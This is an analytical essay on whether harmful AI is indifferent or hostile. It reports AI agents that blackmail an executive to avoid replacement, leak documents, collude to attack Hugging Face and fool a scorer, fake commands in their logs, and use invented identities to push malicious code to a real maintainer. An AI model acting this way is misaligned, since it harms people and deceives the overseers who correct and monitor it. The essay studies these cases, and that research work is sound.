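One apparent solution is to have the AI score something harmless as the worst possible event. Engineers could add a second term, *W*, that heavily penalises any sheet of paper with a certain meaningless string of characters on it. If an error then reversed the whole score, the AI would produce huge numbers of these sheets.

This works only if the sheets count for more than the misery the same resources could cause. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources. It can use each unit to support one happy life (+1 to *V*), support one miserable life (−1 to *V*), or make one sheet (−10 to *W*).

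| Score | 100 happy lives | 100 miserable lives | 100 sheets of paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended, *V* + *W* | 100 | −100 | −1,000 |
| Everything reversed, −*V* − *W* | −100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Only *V* reversed, −*V* + *W* | −100 | 100 | −1,000 |

The AI gives people happy lives under the intended score. If an error reverses the whole score, it makes only paper, which would be no worse for people than paperclips. But if the error reverses only *V*, the AI gets its highest score from misery, and the dummy outcome protects nobody. An AI that learns *V* from a stream of human judgments could easily have an error in *V* alone.

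Yudkowsky rejected the idea for a different reason. Nobody would ordinarily make these sheets, so the AI might work out that the only likely cause of their existence is its own aversion to them. Someone might make them to threaten it, or an error might turn the aversion into a desire. The AI would therefore have a reason to leave *W* out when it designed its successor, which would remove the protection.

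A more elaborate version uses an event that people don't care about but that would happen by itself at least once in the history of the universe. Dropping *W* would then let the event happen, so the AI has a reason to keep *W*. The event also has to be easy to prevent, or the AI would neglect people's welfare to stop it. It must still be so bad by the AI's score that a reversed AI would rather cause it than do anything else.

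### Leaving the worst outcomes out

Yudkowsky preferred not to describe fates worse than death to an early AI. Such an AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any side effects its operators hadn't approved. People labelling examples for it would give death and anything worse the same label, "bad". If an error reversed its score, the AI might kill everyone, but it wouldn't have the information needed to find a worse outcome. On this view, the first powerful AI shouldn't aim to learn all human values.

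This safeguard makes the AI less useful. An AI that gives death and torture the same label has no reason to prefer one to the other, so it would be poorly suited to running a hospital or negotiating with kidnappers. The proposal also assumes that engineers decide what an AI represents, but language models learn from human writing, which includes detailed accounts of cruelty. Even if developers left the worst outcomes out of a model's reward, the model would still represent them.

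### Near misses

An AI's goal can also end up close to human values without a reversed sign. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, called such cases near misses in *Astronomical Suffering from Slightly Misaligned Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He worried that an AI with almost the right goal could cause more suffering than one with a completely wrong goal.

Suppose engineers want an AI to keep as many people as possible alive and happy, but score it only on how many are alive. It might keep billions of people in tiny cells, feed them through tubes and stop them from killing themselves. A paperclip maximiser would have no use for those people and would probably kill them. The outcome might therefore be worse for people when the engineers get half of the goal right than when they fail completely.

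This AI isn't hostile by the earlier test, because making the prisoners slightly more miserable, with everything else held fixed, wouldn't change its score. But unlike the paperclip maximiser and most other indifferent machines, it has a permanent reason to keep its victims alive. Tomasik concluded that, for someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering, partial success at giving an AI human values could be worse than failure.

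How seriously to take this possibility depends on which mistakes engineers are likely to make, and nobody knows that. An AI that kept learning what people want would discover that they hate living in cells and would revise its score. The near miss lasts only if something stops that learning, or if the error is in the learning process itself. Many errors would also do less harm. For example, if someone reversed a bonus that encourages an AI to try new strategies, it would probably stop trying anything and be useless.

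### Would anyone overlook such an obvious bug?

A reversed goal ought to be one of the easiest errors to notice, because the system does the opposite of what it should. In a weak AI, the mistake would show up in the first test. To be dangerous, the reversal would have to happen after the AI was already capable, and then get past every check. A team careful enough to give an AI the right values would presumably also check for a sign error.

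But the error could happen after testing, because many systems keep learning while people use them. Suppose a database records "1" when a user likes an answer, and a programmer changes it so that "1" means a complaint. If nobody updates the program that learns from the database, the system will start learning to give answers that users complain about. Companies also run large training jobs overnight, when staff may not be watching, because idle computers are expensive. And a capable AI with a reversed goal would have the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot to prevent anyone from changing its goal, so it might behave well whenever it expected a test.

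The researchers recognised the 2019 bug as soon as they looked, but by then the training was over. An accidental sign flip in a powerful AI therefore seems unlikely to go unnoticed for long, though the AI might do serious damage even in a short time.

### What insecure code taught a language model

Training can also make a model harmful without any error in the program. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) reported the best-known example in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security hole the answer didn't mention.

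The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines that might make them woozy, and that a user tired of her husband consider a hitman. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it said that AIs should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time across a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate rose to about 50% with GPT-4.1, a later model, and was close to zero in weaker ones. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

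Their comparisons rule out several simple explanations. Models trained on secure code did not become harmful in this way. Neither did models trained to stop refusing dangerous requests, so the effect isn't just a loss of caution. Models trained on the same insecure code also didn't give malicious answers to unrelated questions if the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to express, rather than on the code alone.

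The 20% figure is a poor guide to how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, one referee objected that the main test had only eight questions. On a second set of questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, every model except GPT-4o gave harmful answers about 3% of the time or less. The researchers replied that GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers much more often on that set, and that they were trying to show that the effect exists rather than measure it exactly.

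Later experiments have made emergent misalignment hard to doubt. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurdly wrong advice. The researchers also produced the effect with reinforcement learning that gave higher rewards for inaccurate answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight freely available models with 13 sets of training examples. For 12 of the sets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models showed almost no increase in bad behaviour.

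### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The leading explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it reads, and that bad examples make a bad character more likely. Suppose a model first treats the assistant as almost certainly competent and helpful, with small chances that it is careless or malicious. Under this explanation, seeing three answers with insecure code would raise both of those chances.

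| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing insecure code each time | Probability after three insecure answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and helpful | 98% | 5% | 0.8% |
| Careless | 1% | 90% | 49.6% |
| Malicious | 1% | 90% | 49.6% |

The last column follows from Bayes's rule, which multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the evidence and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the users had asked for insecure code, all three characters would have written it about equally often and the probabilities would hardly have changed, which matches the comparison with the security class. The insecure answers don't show whether a programmer is careless or malicious, which may be part of why the model answers most questions harmlessly. Real training adjusts billions of numbers rather than doing this calculation, but the result may be similar.

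Wang and colleagues looked for these characters inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into about two million recurring patterns, called features, and compared the activity before and after the bad training. One feature that became more active normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the damaged models behave better. Several other important features were related to sarcasm. Some reasoning models also wrote in their chains of reasoning that they had a "bad boy persona".

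Studies from 2026 have tested this account on other models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of activity that exists before any bad training. Blocking this pattern throughout that training reduced the rate of broadly harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untouched model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

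Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test question was to the training examples. The closer a question was, the more harmful the answer was after training. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance increased. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut the rate of harmful answers by about half on average. Models instructed to act evil did not show this pattern.

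These results count against a complete change of character, but less against a partial one. An instruction to be evil applies equally to every question that follows it, whereas a character learned from examples could well appear more often in conversations that resemble them. Distance from the examples also predicts where the harm will appear, but doesn't explain why the answers are malicious rather than merely wrong. However, when Li and colleagues took the internal pattern associated with harm in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more harmful. If a single malicious character were responsible in every case, removing the pattern should have made the model less harmful.

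### A hostile goal or a hostile character?

One referee for *Nature* thought the paper had missed its most interesting implication. Most writing about dangerous AI concerns systems that would harm people for instrumental reasons, such as their own survival. Some of the fine-tuned models' answers fitted that description, but others, according to the *Peer Review File*, expressed pleasure in human suffering. The referee took this as harm valued for its own sake. If so, trainers who had asked only for bad code had turned a helpful assistant into something like a system built to harm.

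The researchers agreed that the models often seemed to misbehave for the sake of misbehaving, but they declined to say that the models had hostile goals, or any goals at all. They pointed out that telling a model it would lose points rather than gain them made no important difference to its behaviour. The published paper calls the harm "non-goal-directed".

The statements of emergently misaligned models don't reveal a consistent goal. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) lists what some of them wrote when asked what they would do with complete freedom. Their answers included creating chaos, gaining personal power, destroying all digital records, replacing human jobs and preserving themselves. Power and survival would be useful for almost any goal, while chaos is closer to harm for its own sake. An agent with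 one final goal would have no reason to name a different one each time, unless it was lying. A model that imitates villains would give this mixture of answers, because fictional villains want all of these things.

Some models that give harmful answers still describe themselves as well-behaved. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained one model on six sets of bad examples and asked each version whether it was more like a well-behaved AI or a harmful one. The versions trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the harmful description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice always chose the well-behaved one. Yet in ten tries per question, these three gave at least one harmful answer to between 65% and 97% of the test questions, depending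 on the version.

The kind of harm varies as well. Domingues and colleagues measured eight types of behaviour, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of these behaviours could differ greatly in which ones they showed. Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice gave more harmful advice.

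An agent with a hostile goal would keep trying when its first attempt failed and would resist attempts to change the goal. Most of these experiments examine single answers, so they can't show whether a model would persist. The models have also been easy to repair. Wang and colleagues found that training on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the harmful answers. On present evidence, these models are better described as sometimes playing a hostile character than as pursuing a hostile goal.

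A model playing a villain can still do harm, whether or not it has a lasting goal. If it had access to someone's bank account, it could empty the account. If it kept notes and worked for weeks, it might also read its own earlier threats and continue in the same style, and its behavior would look more and more like the pursuit of a goal.

Reward models come closer to having a hostile goal because all they do is score text. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports training reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers in a narrow subject, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as the better one. Before this training, one of the models had never preferred the harmful answer in any of seven other subjects, but afterwards it did so in 86% to 97% of cases. A developer who used such a reward model to train an assistant would be rewarding harm, as OpenAI did by accident in 2019 because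 of a sign error in its code, but would find no such error to correct.

### When spite pays

Hostility might also develop because it is useful to the AI. In *Making AIs Less Likely to Be Spiteful* (2023), Nicolas Macé, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk considered AI systems with spite, a desire to frustrate the preferences of others for its own sake. Spite brings an advantage in some games, even though a spiteful agent gives up something it could have used in order to hurt someone else.

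Suppose a developer trains AI agents by making them compete, and keeps the ones that score above the average of their rivals. Two agents have 10 points each. One gives up a point to destroy three of the other's, which leaves it with 9 against 7, and the developer keeps it. In a group of *n* agents, the attacker loses 1 point, while its rivals lose 3/(*n* − 1) on average, so the attack improves the attacker's relative position only if *n* is less than 4. Contests that reward relative success can therefore favour spite, but mostly when few agents compete.

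Spite can also help in bargaining. Suppose one agent proposes how to split 10 points with another, and both get nothing if the second agent refuses. An agent that cares only about its own points will accept 1, since 1 is better than 0. Now suppose it also dislikes the other's gains, so that its score is its own points minus *s* times the other's. It accepts an offer of *x* only if

*x* − *s*(10 − *x*) ≥ 0, which means *x* ≥ 10*s*/(1 + *s*).

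If *s* is a half, the spiteful agent refuses any offer below 3⅓ points, so a proposer who knows this and must offer whole points will offer 4. The agent gets 4 points instead of 1 and never has to carry out its threat to refuse. Shulman's example of an agent that gives itself a desire to retaliate works the same way.

The advantage disappears if both sides are too spiteful. If the proposer dislikes the other's gains with a weight of *t*, it will offer at most 10/(1 + *t*). The two can agree only if *s* times *t* is no more than 1. When both weights are 2, the second agent demands at least 6⅔ points and the proposer will offer at most 3⅓, so they get nothing, even though each may have become spiteful because it gained from spite against milder opponents.

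These calculations show that training could reward spiteful behaviour, but rewarding the behaviour would not by itself give an agent a spiteful final goal. An agent might learn to refuse bad offers only because refusing brings better ones later, and stop refusing once that no longer works. The danger is greater if training makes refusal a fixed preference that the agent takes into new situations, including dealings with people.

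### Threats

Even an agent with no spite may have a reason to harm what another agent values. Suppose a guardian AI protects a town, and a paperclip maximiser wants 100 tonnes of the guardian's metal. It threatens to hurt the townspeople unless it gets the metal. Hurting them would use up 20 tonnes of metal. If the guardian gives in with probability *q*, the threat brings an expected

100*q* − 20(1 − *q*)

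tonnes, which is more than zero whenever *q* is above one-sixth. With *q* at 20%, the threat brings 4 tonnes on average, although the guardian refuses four times out of five and the townspeople suffer each time.

The paperclip maximiser would have ignored the townspeople's pain if the guardian hadn't cared about it. A threat to hurt them is more effective the better the guardian understands and values their welfare, and the strongest threat is the outcome the guardian ranks lowest. Yudkowsky's principle of separation therefore also applies to an AI that works exactly as intended, because blackmail could give someone else a reason to bring about the outcome the AI considers worst.

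The calculation assumes that the paperclip maximiser will carry out its threat. Once the guardian has refused, hurting people only wastes 20 tonnes of metal. The threat is believable if the paperclip maximiser has a reputation to protect, has bound itself in advance, or has made itself value revenge. The guardian could also commit itself to never giving in. If everyone knew this, *q* would be zero and no threat would be worth making. But a threatener might doubt the guardian's commitment and test it, and the townspeople would be hurt as a result.

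### Surrogate goals

Baumann has suggested deflecting such threats by giving an AI a surrogate goal, an extra aversion to something that doesn't matter to anyone, such as a platinum sphere of one exact diameter. If the guardian dislikes such a sphere as much as it dislikes harm to the town, a blackmailer can threaten to make a sphere instead. If the guardian refuses and the blackmailer carries out that threat, nobody is harmed.

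The blackmailer has to prefer the new threat, so the best surrogate takes less metal to threaten than the people it protects, but only slightly less. If making a sphere used up 30 tonnes, the blackmailer would go back to threatening people, which uses only 20. If a sphere took only 5 tonnes, the blackmailer would choose the sphere, but threats would then be worthwhile whenever *q* was above about 5%, so the guardian would face more of them.

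The blackmailer also has to believe that the guardian really dislikes spheres. If it suspects the guardian is pretending, it will expect to get less metal by threatening to make one. The guardian must therefore be willing to give up metal to prevent a sphere as often as it would to protect the town. An AI that can rewrite itself might consider deleting such a strange aversion, as Yudkowsky expected with the sheets of paper. But if the guardian did so, the blackmailer would go back to threatening the townspeople, whom the guardian also wants to protect.

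A surrogate goal can even deflect spite, as long as the spite is directed at the guardian. An agent that wants to frustrate the guardian can do so equally well by making spheres or by hurting the town, so it would choose whichever took less metal. A machine built to hurt the townspeople themselves would gain nothing by making spheres, because its score depends on the people's welfare and not on what the guardian wants.

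## Can behaviour show whether a harmful AI is indifferent or hostile?

By the earlier test, a system is hostile if its score rises when someone is worse off and nothing else changes. Nobody can check this directly in a language model, because no line of its program contains the score. Investigators can instead remove whatever the system gains by doing harm and see whether the harm stops. If a program that locks a hospital's files keeps damaging them after the hospital has paid, the ransom can't fully explain the damage.

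### Removing the gain

Suppose harming someone gains a system *g* points towards its other goals, loses it *c* points through effort and risk, and is worth *h* points in itself. The system does the harm if *g* − *c* + *h* is above zero. The value of *h* is zero for an indifferent system, positive for a hostile one, and negative for one that would rather not hurt anybody. In this invented example, *g* is 5 and *c* is 2.

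| System | Value of the harm itself, *h* | Score for doing harm | Score once the gain is gone | What it does then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | −1 | 2 | −3 | Stops |
| Indifferent | 0 | 3 | −2 | Stops |
| Mildly hostile | 1 | 4 | −1 | Stops |
| Strongly hostile | 3 | 6 | 1 | Carries on |

All four systems do the harm at first, and only the strongly hostile one continues when the gain is removed. The test can therefore miss mild hostility, which would show only if the harm took almost no effort and carried almost no risk. It also fails to distinguish the indifferent system from the reluctant one. An investigator could distinguish them by offering a harmless plan worth 2.5 points. The reluctant system would switch to it, because the harmful plan is worth only 2 points to that system, while the indifferent system would still choose the harmful plan, which is worth 3 points to it.

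A system that keeps causing harm after the gain is removed is not necessarily hostile. It may not believe the gain is gone, or it may be gaining something the investigator overlooked. The emergently misaligned models described earlier gave harmful advice with no obvious gain, yet showed no consistent hostile goal.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) comes closest to a controlled version of this test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers. In a fictional scenario, each model played Alex, an AI agent that read a company's email and could send messages without approval. The emails revealed that an executive named Kyle Johnson was having an affair. In some versions, they also revealed that the company would replace Alex later that day.

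The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmailing Kyle looked like the only option left, though nobody told the models to do it. Colleagues had already tried to change his mind, and the rest of the board could not be reached. In a second scenario, a competitor asked Alex for a military contractor's confidential blueprints.

The researchers varied two possible reasons for doing harm, the threat of replacement and a goal conflict. In the goal conflict, Alex was instructed to serve American interests while the company was turning towards a global outlook. The table shows, for some of the models, the percentage of runs in which each did the harm.

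| Model | Blackmail, with conflict and replacement | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leak, with conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the researchers removed both reasons, no model blackmailed Kyle, and the only leak was by Llama 4 Maverick, once in 100 runs. We would expect this pattern if the models were doing harm as a means to an end. The particular goal mattered little to whether harm occurred at all, but it did affect how often. Claude Opus 4 leaked documents under each of eight different goals, including pairs of opposite ones, at rates ranging from 84% for a goal of protecting individual autonomy to 2% for a goal of putting ethical principles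 first.

Claude Opus 4's 86% blackmail rate in the middle column is harder to explain. In that version Alex had no assigned goal, and the emails said that its successor would have exactly the same priorities, so replacement threatened only Alex's survival. Some models questioned the claim about the successor. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical, or invented a rule that permitted it. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive, bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell to zero in the same version, so different models may blackmail for different reasons.

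The control runs are weaker evidence against hostility than they appear. Blackmail is a bargain, in which the victim can avoid the worst by giving in. A system that wanted Kyle to suffer could skip the bargain and tell his wife. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.6 once told her, posing as an automated security alert, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once told the whole staff, but both disclosures were attempts to stop the replacement. To look for hostility, a control run should count gratuitous disclosures as well as blackmail. A hundred runs without blackmail also don't rule out a rare tendency, since a model that blackmailed people for no reason 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never doing it in 100 runs.

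Anthropic also tried a more contrived scenario, in which Kyle was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen and Alex could cancel the emergency call. With both reasons present, DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it in 94% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65%. The researchers had first excluded every model that cancelled the call more than 1% of the time when neither reason was present, reasoning that these models had misunderstood the scenario. They were probably right, but a model that aimed to kill Kyle without either reason would have produced the same result and been excluded too.

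### What critics made of the experiment

Several critics thought the instructions had produced the result. Zvi Mowshowitz collected some of their reactions in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. One, Wyatt Walls, described a test suggesting that the models' self-preservation depended on a single line of the instructions, which mentioned their ability to continue pursuing their goals. Another mocked researchers who tell an AI to think strategically about its goal and are then surprised when it does.

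Anthropic conceded part of this. It said it had adjusted the prompts until two of its own models misbehaved, and had forced a choice between harm and failure. It had also put the affair right next to the threat, which may have encouraged the models to use every detail, as a character in a story would. It said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

These objections are strong reasons not to treat 96% as a forecast, but much weaker reasons to doubt that the harm was a means to an end. If deleting one line about continuing to pursue a goal removes the blackmail, then the blackmail depended on the goal, and distressing Kyle was not an end in itself.

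The models may also have suspected a test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It classified the scenario as real in 21.4% of 500 runs and blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of those, compared with 6.5% of the runs it classified as an evaluation. A model that was merely acting out a drama might be expected to blackmail more often when it thought it was being evaluated. However, the comparison relies on what the model wrote, and Anthropic warned that this may not match what produced its behaviour.

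### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. This was impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, which the test's designers had not intended. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

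The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They judged that the agents were trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, and less to steal answers.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without using the specified flaws. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. They hoped that private data on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. The investigators used an AI model to classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one motive.

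| Stated motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Damage to Hugging Face is not on the list. One agent had credentials that would have let it delete or restart the company's machines. It did neither, because of what it called huge ethical risks, but it continued with the rest of the attack. Another agent refused to take part. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because that would have meant manipulating a real person. In the earlier table's terms, these few agents look reluctant rather than indifferent. Most of the others noticed that the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway,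 including one that wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents attacked a company to learn how to get past a check they feared, but OpenAI had not set up that check. They could have passed by handing in the flags they already had. Telling them this would have removed most of what they hoped to gain, but nobody did because nobody knew in time what they were trying to achieve.

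Something close to the removal test happened by accident. An agent that had organised much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face might also host the programs it had to break into. Other agents looked for a connection and found none, and the first agent then seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its record ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

The case also shows that an investigator could easily remove the wrong gain. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt, and they described this as altruistic. Anyone who looked only at an agent's own score would have concluded that it kept cheating for no gain, when its gain was the group's success.

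### One software maintainer

Later that month, agents in a test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted individual people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, across seven models, in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated company network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most in a single run, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

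In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get harmful code into a real free software project, using invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. This went on for 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). When a bystander publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and vouched for itself from a second account. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

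The agent had chosen its victims by mistake, as neither developer had anything to do with the test. The name of a project matched a word used in the test, which led the agent to the first developer, and another coincidence led it to the second. It reasoned that a computer inside the test would install their software and give it a way in.

To the maintainer, this would have looked like a vendetta, because a stranger had researched them, returned after each refusal and lied when challenged. But the agent needed the maintainer only because they had permission to change the software. If someone else had taken over the project halfway through, the agent would presumably have started writing to that person instead, whereas a system built to harm the original maintainer would have followed them to their next job. An indifferent system can therefore single out one person and pursue them persistently.

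AISI said the agent did all this to complete its task. Critics mostly accepted that explanation, though they disagreed about how much blame belongs to the people who set the task. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried that agents kept choosing routes their operators had not authorised. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", a name that recalls the literally granted wish in *The Monkey's Paw*. None of them suggested that the agent was hostile to the maintainer.

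### When the agent learns that its victim is real

Because Mythos 5 still exists, researchers could rerun the situation in simulated copies of AISI's test, as reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The model often decided that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

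Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the attacks continued even after the researchers had repeatedly told the model that its victims were real and unconnected with the test. Anthropic itself reran the test from one point in the original record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the reruns, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

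An indifferent system should not change its behaviour when it is told that a victim is real, because the victim's welfare isn't part of its score. But it should stop attacking when it is told that the victim has no connection with the test, because the attack can no longer raise that score. Mythos 5 had both pieces of information and carried on, so it seems at first to have failed the removal test.

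More likely, the model never accepted that it had nothing left to gain. The original maintainer had no connection with the test either, but the model attacked because it believed there was one. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) quotes it reasoning that GitHub, the website that hosts the software, was probably "genuinely real", but it still concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. A system acts on what it expects to gain, so an investigator has to change that expectation, which is difficult when the model explains away inconvenient facts.

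A cleaner experiment would give the agent the protected data halfway through and see whether it wrote to the maintainer again. AISI's runs only partly approximate this. In some, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe no legitimate solution existed, which would give it a reason to cheat. In others, agents went beyond the task even though they had instructions for solving it properly. But those instructions didn't give them the answer, so cheating may still have looked easier.

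### When people choose the victims

In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed the Chinese state sponsored. The group's operators targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each attack. The operators had told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was testing clients' defences.

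The operators wanted information, and would not have needed to break in if they could have bought it from an employee. By the earlier test, then, even they were not hostile. Claude had even less reason to harm anyone. It was carrying out tasks for people who had lied to it, and might sincerely have described its work as helping the organisations it was robbing. The campaign ended for these users when Anthropic closed their accounts.

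The four cases differ most in who chose the victim. The last row of the table shows the earlier system with the score −*w* for comparison.

| Case | Who chose the victim | What the harm was for | What would have ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail experiment | Researchers | Avoiding replacement or serving an assigned goal | Removing both reasons, which did end it |
| Hugging Face | The agents | Mainly learning how the scoring worked | Probably, learning that the feared check did not exist |
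| AISI's test | An agent, by mistake | Reaching data in a simulated network | Perhaps having the data already |
| GTG-1002 | The operators | Information | The operators getting it elsewhere, or losing access to Claude |
| A system with the score −*w* | Its builder | The harm itself | Disabling the system, or the target having nothing left to lose |

The choice of victim is a poor sign of hostility. In AISI's test, an agent without apparent malice singled out a particular person, and in the spying campaign, people with a deliberate plan used a model that was not hostile to anyone. The last column is more informative, but only its entry for the blackmail experiment has been tested under controlled conditions. The other entries are inferences about what would have happened.

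### How far to trust the records

Most of the evidence about motives comes from the reasoning that models write before they act. This reasoning can differ from what determines their behaviour, as with the invalid excuses that Järviniemi and colleagues found. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as evidence of a real failure even when the model writes that it believes it is in a simulation.

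Agents can also tamper with the record. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked commands. The fakes they found were all small, obvious trials, but a skilful one would be harder to find. The investigators had six days to study more than a thousand very long records, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

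The investigators could not run the experiment that would help most, because about 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model that the company had since deactivated. They had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, none of them about whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove unpublished information from their report, though they wrote that no removal important to their conclusions went undisclosed. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, thought these terms far too restrictive and wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. METR itself wants independent researchers to lead or review such inquiries, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

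In the other cases, too, the investigators had an interest in the answer. Anthropic designed the blackmail experiment, sold the model that GTG-1002 used, and analysed Mythos 5's behaviour. AISI does not sell models, but it was investigating a test that it had run without adequate monitoring. The Mythos 5 findings are more credible because AISI (2026) and Anthropic studied the model separately. However, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models realised they were being tested.

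That dispute also affects the removal test. A capable hostile system that recognised the test would have a reason to stop when the gain disappeared, as an indifferent one would, and wait until nobody was watching to resume. Stopping is therefore most convincing as evidence of indifference when the system is weak or could not have known it was being tested.

The victim may not be able to tell whether the agent is indifferent or hostile. If the maintainer had accepted the code, everyone who installed the software would have had the same malicious program on their computer, whatever the agent's reason for putting it there. The agent's behaviour might have differed only later, because an indifferent agent would have had no further use for those computers once it had its data, while a hostile one would have gone on to do more harm.

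## Who would build a system for harm, and how likely is each danger?

An indifferent AI can come from a company that is only trying to make a profit. Unless it results from an accident such as a sign flip, a system built to harm needs a builder who wants to hurt someone and is able to make a machine that will do it. Many people and governments want to hurt someone, but far fewer want the worst possible outcome for their victims, because most have some other goal and would stop once they achieved it.

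### What the possible builders want

In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) listed 11 kinds of people and organisations that might create a malevolent AI on purpose, and said the list was far from complete. The first two columns of the table follow their list, and the third gives a rough judgment of what would satisfy each builder.

| Builder | What they want | What would satisfy them |
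|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Dominance, through cyber weapons and robot soldiers | The enemy's defeat |
| Governments | Hegemony, control over people, or the fall of other governments | Obedience, or a friendlier neighbour |
| Corporations | A monopoly | Competitors leaving the market |
| Villains | To take over the world | Power |
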